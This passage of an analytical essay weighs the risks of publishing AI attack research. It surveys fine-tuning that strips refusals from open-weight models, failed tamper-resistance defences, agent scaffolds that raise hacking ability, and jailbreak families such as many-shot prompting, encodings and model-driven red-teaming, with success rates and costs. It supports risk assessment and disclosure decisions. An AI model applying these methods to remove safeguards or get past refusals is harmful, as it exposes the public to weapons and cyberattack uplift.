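In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, also from FAR.AI, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured ability more carefully. They tested Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion, each with and without its refusals. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while those without refusals complied with up to 95%. Removing refusals barely changed scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons.

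Fine-tuning lowered the quality of free-form answers by 10 to 30 percentage points on harmless trivia questions, with smaller losses for larger models. A second method, which edits the weights directly without training, caused almost no loss. Developers of stronger models therefore cannot rely on a loss of quality to protect them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI made the most thorough attempt to find out what a capable attacker could do. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it attacked the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary who has technical skill and several million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers first brought the model's refusal rate close to zero while preserving its scores on a demanding science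 test, then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

Results differed between the two fields. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The gain came partly from the missing refusals and partly from better ability, especially in searching the web. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

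Fine-tuning barely changed performance in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and its scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it got hints. The failures were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches. A few more rounds of specialised training could not fix them because the model had already been trained extensively on long tasks.

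Fine-tuning gives an attacker the capabilities that the safeguards were blocking, plus a little extra skill if the attacker has the money, but it does not turn a weak model into a strong one. The attacker's gain depends on how capable the underlying model is and how firmly it refused before fine-tuning. Open-weight models may refuse cyber tasks only weakly even now, since DeepSeek V4-Pro complied after a few retries in AISI's tests.

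OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with its own closed model o3 and with the best open-weight models from other developers. It had judged o3 to be below "High", the level beneath "Critical" in its classification, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned model was generally weaker than o3, though the two performed about equally in outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. A group of company advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned version had not reached High. OpenAI released the original model but kept the fine-tuned weights private and published only an outline of the method.

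OpenAI was judging its own product, but the comparison was strict in one respect. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get for free and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The reasoning has a more serious weakness, which they point out. If each developer asks only whether its model goes much beyond existing open models, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without any single release seeming significant. They recommend also weighing a model's absolute level of ability. The result is also more than a year old, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are far better at hacking than o3 was.

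### Whether larger models are easier to strip

Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from fine-tuning faster than smaller ones, which suggests that the technique may not fade out by itself as models improve. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same mostly harmless data with a small share of harmful examples, and measured how much harmful behaviour each picked up. For training that targets refusals, the relationship between model size and harmful behaviour was statistically significant after every round.

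Google's Gemma 2 series probably showed the opposite trend, with larger models less affected than smaller ones. The researchers put the probability that this trend was real above 90% for this kind of training. Gemma 2's smallest model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the larger ones may only look robust by comparison. Another possibility is that Google happened to find something protective.

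Nobody has settled why larger models are more susceptible. The simplest explanation is that they learn everything, including harmful behaviour, from fewer examples. If so, the trend will continue as long as developers keep making models that learn more efficiently. Alternatively, safety training may be shallower in larger models. Bowen and colleagues suggest comparing how fast models of different sizes learn harmless behaviours, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

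Size does create one obstacle, because fine-tuning larger models requires more expensive hardware. A group with eight high-end processors could not run its standard procedure on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 and had to use a compressed version of the model. But once one person with enough hardware removes the safeguards and shares the result, anyone can download it. Wallace and colleagues note that the public can already get "uncensored" copies of many open-weight models.

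To compare potential harm across model sizes, Dombrowski's group multiplied the rate at which each model complied with dangerous requests by its accuracy on the harmless knowledge test. They used a harmless test because nobody can safely publish one with real weapons questions and answers. With safeguards in place, the product stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, whatever their size. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests with safeguards removed, the product would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest.

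This probably understates the difference. The test offers four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would score 25%. The largest model is 60 points above that, twice as far as the smallest, which is 30 points above. The product also cannot exceed 1, so it would barely rise as models that already know most of the answers improve further. Larger models in one family are only a rough substitute for later models. Still, somebody who tested only the released versions would have seen flat results while the underlying ability grew.

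### Defences and how they fared

Any defence for an open-weight model has to be in the weights. One approach is to train the model so that later tampering fails. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used this approach to protect refusals and restrictions on weapons knowledge, and claimed that their method was the first to withstand a rigorous set of attacks.

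Their claim did not last the year. Qi, who had led the 2023 study, re-examined this method and another one with several colleagues in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). As Dombrowski and colleagues summarise the work, small differences in how an attacker sets up the training were enough to remove the protection. O'Brien and colleagues add that it also made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. According to their review of the field, attackers can undo every such defence within several hundred training steps, and often fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

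Part of the difficulty is that defenders test a safeguard against the attacks they thought of, and attackers can try others. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning raised success rates against models with such safeguards from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data leaves a model with less knowledge that an attacker could unlock. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats. The stronger filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. Even the more elaborate filter, which used a second model to check suspicious texts, needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. The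 filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and performed as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, roughly two thousand books' worth. That is more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. An attacker who wants the knowledge back must now find and assemble it, which somebody without training in biology would struggle to do.

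A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences the group tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that paired fine-tuning with such material. This weakness matters more as models improve, because a stronger model will probably make better use of a document it has just read. The experiment also used small models, about a sixtieth the size of the largest Llama 3, and a larger one might piece together some of the missing knowledge from general science.

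OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering of pretraining data does not work. The company had cut several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way. O'Brien's group removed suspect documents altogether, which may explain their better result.

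Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. The details of a pathogen are fairly easy to separate from the rest of science. But breaking into a computer network draws on programming, system administration and the ability to carry out long tasks, all of which customers want, so filtering them out would remove most of a model's commercial value. Filtering therefore probably helps least against hacking, the field where open-weight models are advancing most worryingly. Developers must also decide on the filter before pretraining, so it cannot protect models that people have already downloaded.

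### Stripped models and the free baseline

Fine-tuning that removes safeguards from open-weight models is a technique whose harm grows as models improve. It has worked on each new generation since 2023, larger models seem easier to strip of their safeguards, and the capabilities it unlocks grow with every release. No published method reliably prevents it, except perhaps leaving specific knowledge out of the model. This is less true of fine-tuning services, where the provider can block a known attack for all users, though providers have not always done so.

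What researchers publish now has little effect on the harm, because open-weight models with their safeguards removed are already free to download. The first papers, in 2023, may have made this happen a little sooner, but several groups were reaching the same result, and withholding the details probably delayed it by months at most.

The developer's decision to release a model is now the one that matters. Refusal training in an open-weight model may stop a curious teenager or prevent an accident, but anyone assessing the release should assume that determined users will have a version without it. Murphy and colleagues recommend treating any fine-tunable model as the most dangerous version of itself.

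Publishing a method that defeats a new kind of defence could still do harm. Suppose developers began filtering information about biological threats out of their pretraining data, and somebody found a cheap way to restore the knowledge without collecting it first. Publishing that method would let attackers recover the knowledge in every model that relied on the filter. So far, though, the defences that researchers have broken were mostly experimental and protected few models that people used.

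## Scaffolds that draw more capability out of a model

A scaffold changes what a model has to work with but, unlike fine-tuning, leaves its weights unchanged. Anyone who can send requests to a model can therefore build a scaffold for it, even if the developer keeps the weights private. Scaffolds are meant to narrow the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in a plain test and what it does with good tools and effort.

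The gap between a model's measured performance and its full capability can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. Researchers can only compare one attempt with a better one, not measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible way to use a model.

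### What a scaffold supplies

On its own, a language model only produces text. To repair a program or break into a network, it needs software that runs its commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the design of that software determines what information the model receives, which actions it can take, and whether its errors spread or get corrected.

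In the simplest scaffold, the model takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. METR also uses a more elaborate one, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out the action with the highest rating. On long tasks a scaffold may also manage the model's memory, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

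Safety evaluators build scaffolds to find out how much a model can do, as attackers would. An evaluator who gives a model poor tools may judge it harmless, and someone with better tools may prove otherwise after release. Fine-tuning can serve the same purpose, as when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

Evaluators have less time than attackers. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others. Attackers can keep improving theirs for as long as a model is available. In an evaluation protocol, METR (2024) therefore suggests adding a safety margin for abilities that the developer, or an outsider who had stolen the weights, might unlock later.

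### Multiplying ability or standing in for it

A scaffold might multiply a model's ability. If it doubles every model's time horizon, for example, it would extend one model's horizon from one hour to two and a later model's from 8 hours to 16, so the gain would grow from one hour to eight.

The scaffold might instead make up for an ability the model lacks, for example by including ready-made commands that the one-hour model couldn't write. A later model that can write those commands itself gains nothing from them, so the scaffold becomes less useful as models improve.

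Scaffolds mostly use a model as its developer intended, so there is no single flaw to patch, and the expected harm from disclosing one depends almost entirely on how much capability it adds. A scaffold that multiplies a model's ability will do most of its harm with future models, while one that substitutes for missing ability will do most of its harm soon after publication.

Percentage scores can make it hard to tell whether a scaffold's effect fades as models improve. A scaffold that halves a model's failures adds 25 points to a score of 50% but only 5 points to a score of 90%, so its effect seems to fade even though it removes the same share of failures each time.

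### Gains measured in training compute

One way around this is to convert every gain into the same unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. If a model with a scaffold performs as well as an unaided model trained with five times as much compute, the "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

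"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) surveyed scaffolds, prompting methods, tools and fine-tuning, and estimated how many times more training compute a model would need to match each improvement. Most of these gains were above 5 and some were above 20. A small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts and arithmetic. A scaffold that let a model plan and learn from its mistakes had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, though it cost about 80 times as much to run. The one-time cost of these improvements was usually under 1% of the cost of pretraining, so many more people could afford them than could afford to train a frontier model.

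Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's papers, without running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also applied to particular tasks, whereas extra training improves a model more generally.

They found hints that the gains grow as models improve. Some methods worked only once models were large enough, and asking a model to reason step by step usually helped larger models more. But they called the relationship between the gain and training compute an open question. The step-by-step example has since become more complicated, because developers began training models to reason this way without being asked, so a prompt that asks for it probably adds much less now.

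If training compute and time horizons both grow exponentially, a scaffold with a constant compute-equivalent gain would still become more harmful. It gives every model the same head start, and each year that head start adds more hours to the length of task a model can complete. A constant lag between frontier and free models also grows when measured in hours of work.

### An agent that only GPT-4 could use

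Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested one scaffold on ten models. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet patched. The researchers reproduced 15 of these flaws from real software in an isolated environment and gave each model a simple loop, some general-purpose tools and the public description of the flaw.

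GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws at least once in five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Fang and colleagues thought the weaker models were much worse at using tools. If so, the scaffold was useless to them because they couldn't operate it. Without the description of the flaw, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, so it was much better at exploiting a known flaw than at finding one.

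The test had only 15 tasks and didn't include GPT-4 without the scaffold, so it can't precisely measure the scaffold's contribution. But it does show that an unchanged scaffold can go from useless to dangerous when somebody connects it to a better model.

### A toolkit that newer models need less

In 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. They built a toolkit that translates a model's general intention, such as moving to another machine, into the exact commands needed. Without it, none of the models completed an attack on any network, and only one stole even a single file. With it, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more.

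By early 2026, a newer model could sometimes succeed without the toolkit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on "a minority of the networks" using only standard, freely available tools. On one that simulated the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Sonnet 4.5 recognised the published flaw behind the breach and wrote the code to exploit it, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.5 without the toolkit had misread the situation and given up.

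Anthropic infers from this comparison that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan an attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. The toolkit supplied that knowledge, which the newer model already had, so the scaffold compensated for a missing ability.

The toolkit was still useful, though. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five attempts on the Equifax network, and on five of the nine networks in the newer tests it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. The simulations had no active defences, and the Equifax flaw was old and well documented.

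Together with the results from Fang's group, this suggests that both hypotheses are partly right. On any one task, a scaffold adds nothing while models are too weak to use it, then helps, then stops helping once models can do the task alone. Meanwhile, better models can use the same scaffold on harder tasks.

### Easy and hard tasks

If that is right, strong models should gain little from scaffolds on easy tasks and a lot on hard ones. Starace's experiment, the most direct test, compared five recent models on general office-style tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted 53 easier and 86 harder tasks with three scaffolds: a simple loop, a planner that hands its plan to an executor, and a team in which one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third reviews.

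Starace preregistered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs that a software fault spoiled. The three Claude models are listed from weakest to strongest.

| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
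| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier tasks but failed on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% with its worst scaffold and 84% with its best. On the harder tasks, the team scaffold beat the simple loop by 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, as one would expect if scaffolds multiply ability.

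The large gap between Haiku's best and worst scores on easier tasks came from a scaffold that hurt its performance. Haiku's score fell to about 23% when it had to follow a plan it had written beforehand. Such a gap therefore doesn't always measure how much a good scaffold helps.

The other two scaffolds shared a set of tools that differed from the simple loop's, and they helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so much of the gain may come from the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, and a model that plans as it reasons might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan. Counting the spoiled runs as failures cuts the gap for Opus on harder tasks from 28 points to 14.

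GPT-5.5 and Gemini also gained much less from the team scaffold than Opus did, though all three were flagship models. How much a scaffold helps seems to depend on which company trained the model as well as how strong the model is, so someone who publishes a scaffold can't assume it will have the same effect on another developer's next model.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also found the effects of the model and the scaffold hard to separate. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each worked with three scaffolds, and the same model solved different tasks depending on the scaffold. The scaffold limited the routes to a solution, and each model determined how well it used them.

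### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

Switching from a good scaffold to a better one makes much less difference. METR (2026) tested whether the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models would outperform its general-purpose scaffolds on its time-horizon tasks. When it resampled its results many times, Anthropic's product beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's product beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

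METR suggests this is because people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes along, whereas its tests had no human user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. METR also thought small changes to the products might moderately improve their results.

These results fit an untested hypothesis from *Harness Engineering* (2026) that an agent with no tools or memory can do nothing, that a few basic components quickly raise its success rate, and that further work on the scaffold mostly improves safety and convenience. If so, most of the dangerous gain comes from components that are already free and widely known, and publishing a slightly better general scaffold adds little to what people can already get for free.

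A better scaffold may still save an attacker money. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed the amount of text a model processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed the same model's success rate by no more than 8 points. An attacker with a fixed budget could use such savings to make many more attempts. Evaluators who report only success rates would miss these savings.

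### More time and more attempts

Some elicitation needs only more computing. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, and no outside help. They tested an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The attacker could give the model more or longer attempts, let it revise its own instructions or scaffold, or train it on its own successes.

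The model solved 58% of the puzzles in a single attempt with the original scaffold. The best of these changes raised that to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. This is partly because a hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, so there is no need to judge which of many attempts succeeded.

The 40% figure applies to targets that an attacker can try repeatedly from the same starting point, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer. A live system may lock an account or alert somebody after a few failures, so the improvement has to come from preparation, which the researchers found demanding for a small budget. They also tested only one model, so their result shows that elicitation takes few resources but not whether it adds more capability to a stronger model.

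AISI ran frontier models with large computing budgets on tests of hacking, software, mathematics and other work, and found that fixed budgets can underestimate ability, "especially for newer models". In the hacking tests, models could solve about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The ability to use a large budget well seemed to depend on the model, though AISI could not precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

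When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Anthropic's coding product, the measured time horizon barely changed. This differs from AISI's finding, but both can be true because METR tested software and research tasks on one model, while AISI tested other tasks on several. AISI's finding is clearer evidence of multiplying. Researchers can't keep the idea of a longer run secret, so this part of the elicitation gap will be available to attackers whatever anyone publishes.

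Attackers do seem to build scaffolds of their own. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users no longer stood out for their technical skill, but for the software they had built to link the stages of an attack with little human involvement, which it called the "more durable differentiator". The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and if its ratings of danger already took account of automation, that would partly explain the pattern. Still, the finding agrees with the laboratory results on one point, that moving from a chat window to a working scaffold matters far more than moving from one good scaffold to another.

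### The prompt that Fang's group withheld

In 2024, Fang and colleagues described their agent's structure and the kinds of tools it had, and reported that the whole program was only 91 lines of code. They withheld its prompt, which was about a thousand tokens long, after OpenAI asked them not to release it, but offered to share it on request.

There was some reason for care. At an average of $3.52 per run and a 40% success rate, each successful exploit cost about $8.80, compared with an estimated $25 for a human expert. None of the vulnerability scanners or open-weight models tested could do the same work, so free tools offered almost no automation of this kind.

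But the withheld prompt was probably the easiest part to replace. By the group's description, it told the agent to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. A competent programmer who had read the paper could have written something similar in an afternoon and improved it by trial and error. It was more useful for an attacker to know that GPT-4 could do this at all, and the abstract included that finding. Bostrom calls this kind of information an idea hazard, as distinct from a data hazard such as the prompt.

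Later models did not need the prompt. Sonnet 4.5 wrote an exploit for the Equifax flaw without a lookup or repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as able to turn flaws into working components and join them into complete attacks. Writing about the same model, AISI said that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Open-weight models have also improved greatly, as GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox showed.

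So withholding the prompt gained a little time at most. I still think the choice was reasonable, because it did little to hinder other researchers, who could ask for the prompt.

The group's follow-up might have deserved more caution. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how teams of agents that shared information exploited unpublished flaws, which the single agent had mostly failed to do. A scaffold that enables a new type of attack adds more to what is already freely available than a prompt for an attack that any good programmer could automate.

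Even then, secrecy may help less with each generation of models. The modest model that Wei's group used could already improve its own scaffold, and models that program better can presumably write better ones. Withholding a scaffold is less useful if attackers will soon be able to ask a model to build it.

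## Jailbreak families that carry over to stronger models

An attacker needs only an account and a text box to use a jailbreak, so jailbreaks are easier to try than fine-tuning or scaffolds. Individual jailbreaks are also easier to stop, since the developer of a closed model can block a prompt once it becomes known.

A family of jailbreaks is harder to stop than a single prompt, because its members may have no wording in common. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for FAR.AI with 67 techniques, nearly all from public papers, code and forums. They adapted most of the techniques instead of copying them, because developers block prompts that circulate widely. "What transfers is the underlying mechanism," they write. Whether a family found today will work on next year's models depends on how long the weakness behind it lasts and whether that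 weakness grows or shrinks as models become more capable.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. They identified two weaknesses in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a developer trains one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can construct a situation in which following the instructions, or continuing the text naturally, means not refusing. The model's training then favours both complying and refusing, and sometimes the tendency to comply is stronger. Role-play and appeals to authority seem to work this way, as do long conversations in which each request goes slightly further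 than the last.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining exposes a model to a far wider range of languages, formats and codes than safety training, which consists mostly of ordinary requests in ordinary prose. The model can therefore understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse, and a harmful request in an unusual format may draw on its knowledge without triggering a refusal.

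Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt built new attacks on these two weaknesses and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on every prompt in a set of unsafe requests that the developers had used for testing. The researchers argued that making models larger would not solve either problem, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. As long as customers want helpful models, helpfulness and refusal will sometimes conflict. Safety training also may not yet cover each new ability that a model gains from pretraining.

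A jailbreak family can still become ineffective if a developer extends safety training to cover the gap it exploits. In Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried six fixed disguises, including encodings and stock role-play, about 47,000 times on each of two Anthropic models. They worked in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Many of the attacks *Jailbroken* described in 2023 have almost stopped working on these models, at least in their simple forms.

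### Attacks that need a capable model

Some attacks fail on weak models because the model does not understand them. A model that cannot decode an encoded request gives a confused reply, which is harmless, but not because of its safeguards. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow some of the attacks that worked on GPT-4. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2025) studied attacks that use artificial encodings of adjustable complexity. More capable models were more severely affected, and the encodings that worked best on them were more complex.

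A technique that relies on an encoding may produce nonsense on a small model but still work on a later model that can read the encoding. A researcher who tests only the small model could easily conclude that the technique is useless.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2024) describes the best-known of these attacks, which fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. A handful of examples did little, but the attack grew stronger with more of them, following a power law in which each doubling of their number improved it by a similar proportion. The attack had become practical only because developers had recently increased how much text a model could read at once.

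Anil's group also compared models of different sizes and found that the attack needed fewer examples to work on larger ones. The attack is a form of in-context learning, which larger models do better, so an improvement that helps customers also helps attackers. Training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic published the work partly to speed up fixes at other companies.

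The size comparison comes from one developer's models of the Claude 2 period, so it cannot show what happens across companies or under later safeguards. FAR.AI's toolkit now includes shorter versions of the same idea among its standard building blocks, and two of the four models that Timm's group tested resisted everything in the toolkit.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Many jailbreaks work by persuading the model or disguising the purpose of a request. These might fail more often as models get better at recognising what a user wants.

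Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this by having models attack one another. They removed refusals from 22 open-weight models to use them as attackers and aimed them at 29 targets, including closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In more than 600 pairings, the attacker rewrote a harmful request in up to 25 ways, usually after seeing how the target had replied. The researchers measured each model's ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked.

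Success depended on the gap between the two scores. Because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, they converted each score p with the function logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. The gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. For the median target model, the fitted line was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The formula predicts that 31% of harmful requests get through when the attacker and the target both score 80% on MMLU-Pro. The rate rises to about 71% if the target scores only 60%, and falls to 8% if the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%. The formula also suggests that human testers, whose ability stays roughly fixed, will become less effective once models surpass them.

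The forecast has weaknesses, several of which the researchers point out. MMLU-Pro is a stand-in for the ability to attack or resist. The study used four kinds of attack, whereas people try many more and apply what they learn from one target to the next. Newer models also tend to have higher scores and more safety work, so part of the apparent effect of ability may come from safety work. Four early Llama models resisted far better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov's group attributes to unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

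Attacker models also improve. In the same experiments, an attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its own score, so each strong open-weight release makes models already in service easier to break. Once someone publishes a procedure in which an attacker model writes the jailbreaks, anyone can later run it with a better attacker, whereas a fixed prompt doesn't improve this way. If open-weight models continue to trail the frontier by a few months, the gap between attacker and target may stay about the same, and the procedure may keep working at about the same rate on more capable targets.

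Panfilov's group also found that attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with their scores in technical subjects. They suspect that good attackers rely on persuasion. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because stronger models score higher on nearly everything.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied size more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Larger models learned more from each attack example in training, but each round of that training required more computing. When both sides used more computing, the attacker benefited more at every size tested, though the trend left open the possibility that defenders of very large models would eventually gain the advantage.

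The many-shot result and Panfilov's result are compatible because many-shot prompts exploit an ability that improves as models do, while persuasion and disguise have to get past one. Developers therefore cannot assume that better models will be safer, and a researcher who finds a new jailbreak family has to ask whether it exploits a growing ability or has to overcome one.

### How much depends on the developer

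*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports results from AISI's two years of trying to break leading models before and after release. Davies's team at AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. Finding one took about ten minutes on one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours on a model released six months later. The team had broken every model it had tried.

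Davies credits this roughly fortyfold improvement mainly to developers' investment, for example in classifiers and extra training against attacks. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks somewhat better, but differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Panfilov's group found a much closer relationship. Their targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3, which makes the effect of ability easier to see, and they left the four early Llama models out of the fit. Among fairly capable models, the developer's effort seems to matter more than ability.

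Hours of work are a rough measure of difficulty, as Davies says. His team got better at attacking during the same period, so the later test, which took seven hours, was probably more than forty times as hard as the earlier one.

FAR.AI's leaderboard compared developers at a single point in time, July 2026. Timm's group combined their 67 techniques into attacks and ran the same attacks on four leading models, using requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and experts composed another 500. The group called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of these two fields. The cost column shows the estimated amount an attacker with the group's tools would spend on random search before finding a universal jailbreak.

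| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The lower bound for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). For hacking alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $24.

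On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The fields where random attacks did best were nearly always those where expert attacks did best too, so the experts did not find new kinds of weakness. Knowing which techniques to combine made the attacks much more efficient, so a published ranking of public techniques would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

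A zero in the table does not rule out working jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so if the random sample was typical of them, several hundred thousand working jailbreaks could exist without the test finding one. Timm's group also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are often stronger, and AISI's experience suggests that a determined team would find a jailbreak that works.

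The leaderboard gives fairly strong evidence about how weaknesses carry over from one model to its successor. The predecessors of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. Grok 4.5, though more capable than Grok 4.3, did better only in biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks that experts found fell from ten to none, presumably because the company worked on that field. In the other four fields, it had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

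Cisco, which sells AI security products, reached a similar conclusion by testing attacks that continue after the model's first reply. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), it reported that these attacks succeeded 26% to 93% of the time against eight open-weight models, two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. In 2026, it found rates from 8% to 88% on closed frontier models. In both studies, the models with the largest gap between long-conversation and single-message success rates tended to come from companies whose public statements stress capability over safety. Public statements are a loose measure of a company's priorities, but the range among closed models is too wide for ability alone to explain.

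### What still works on the newest models

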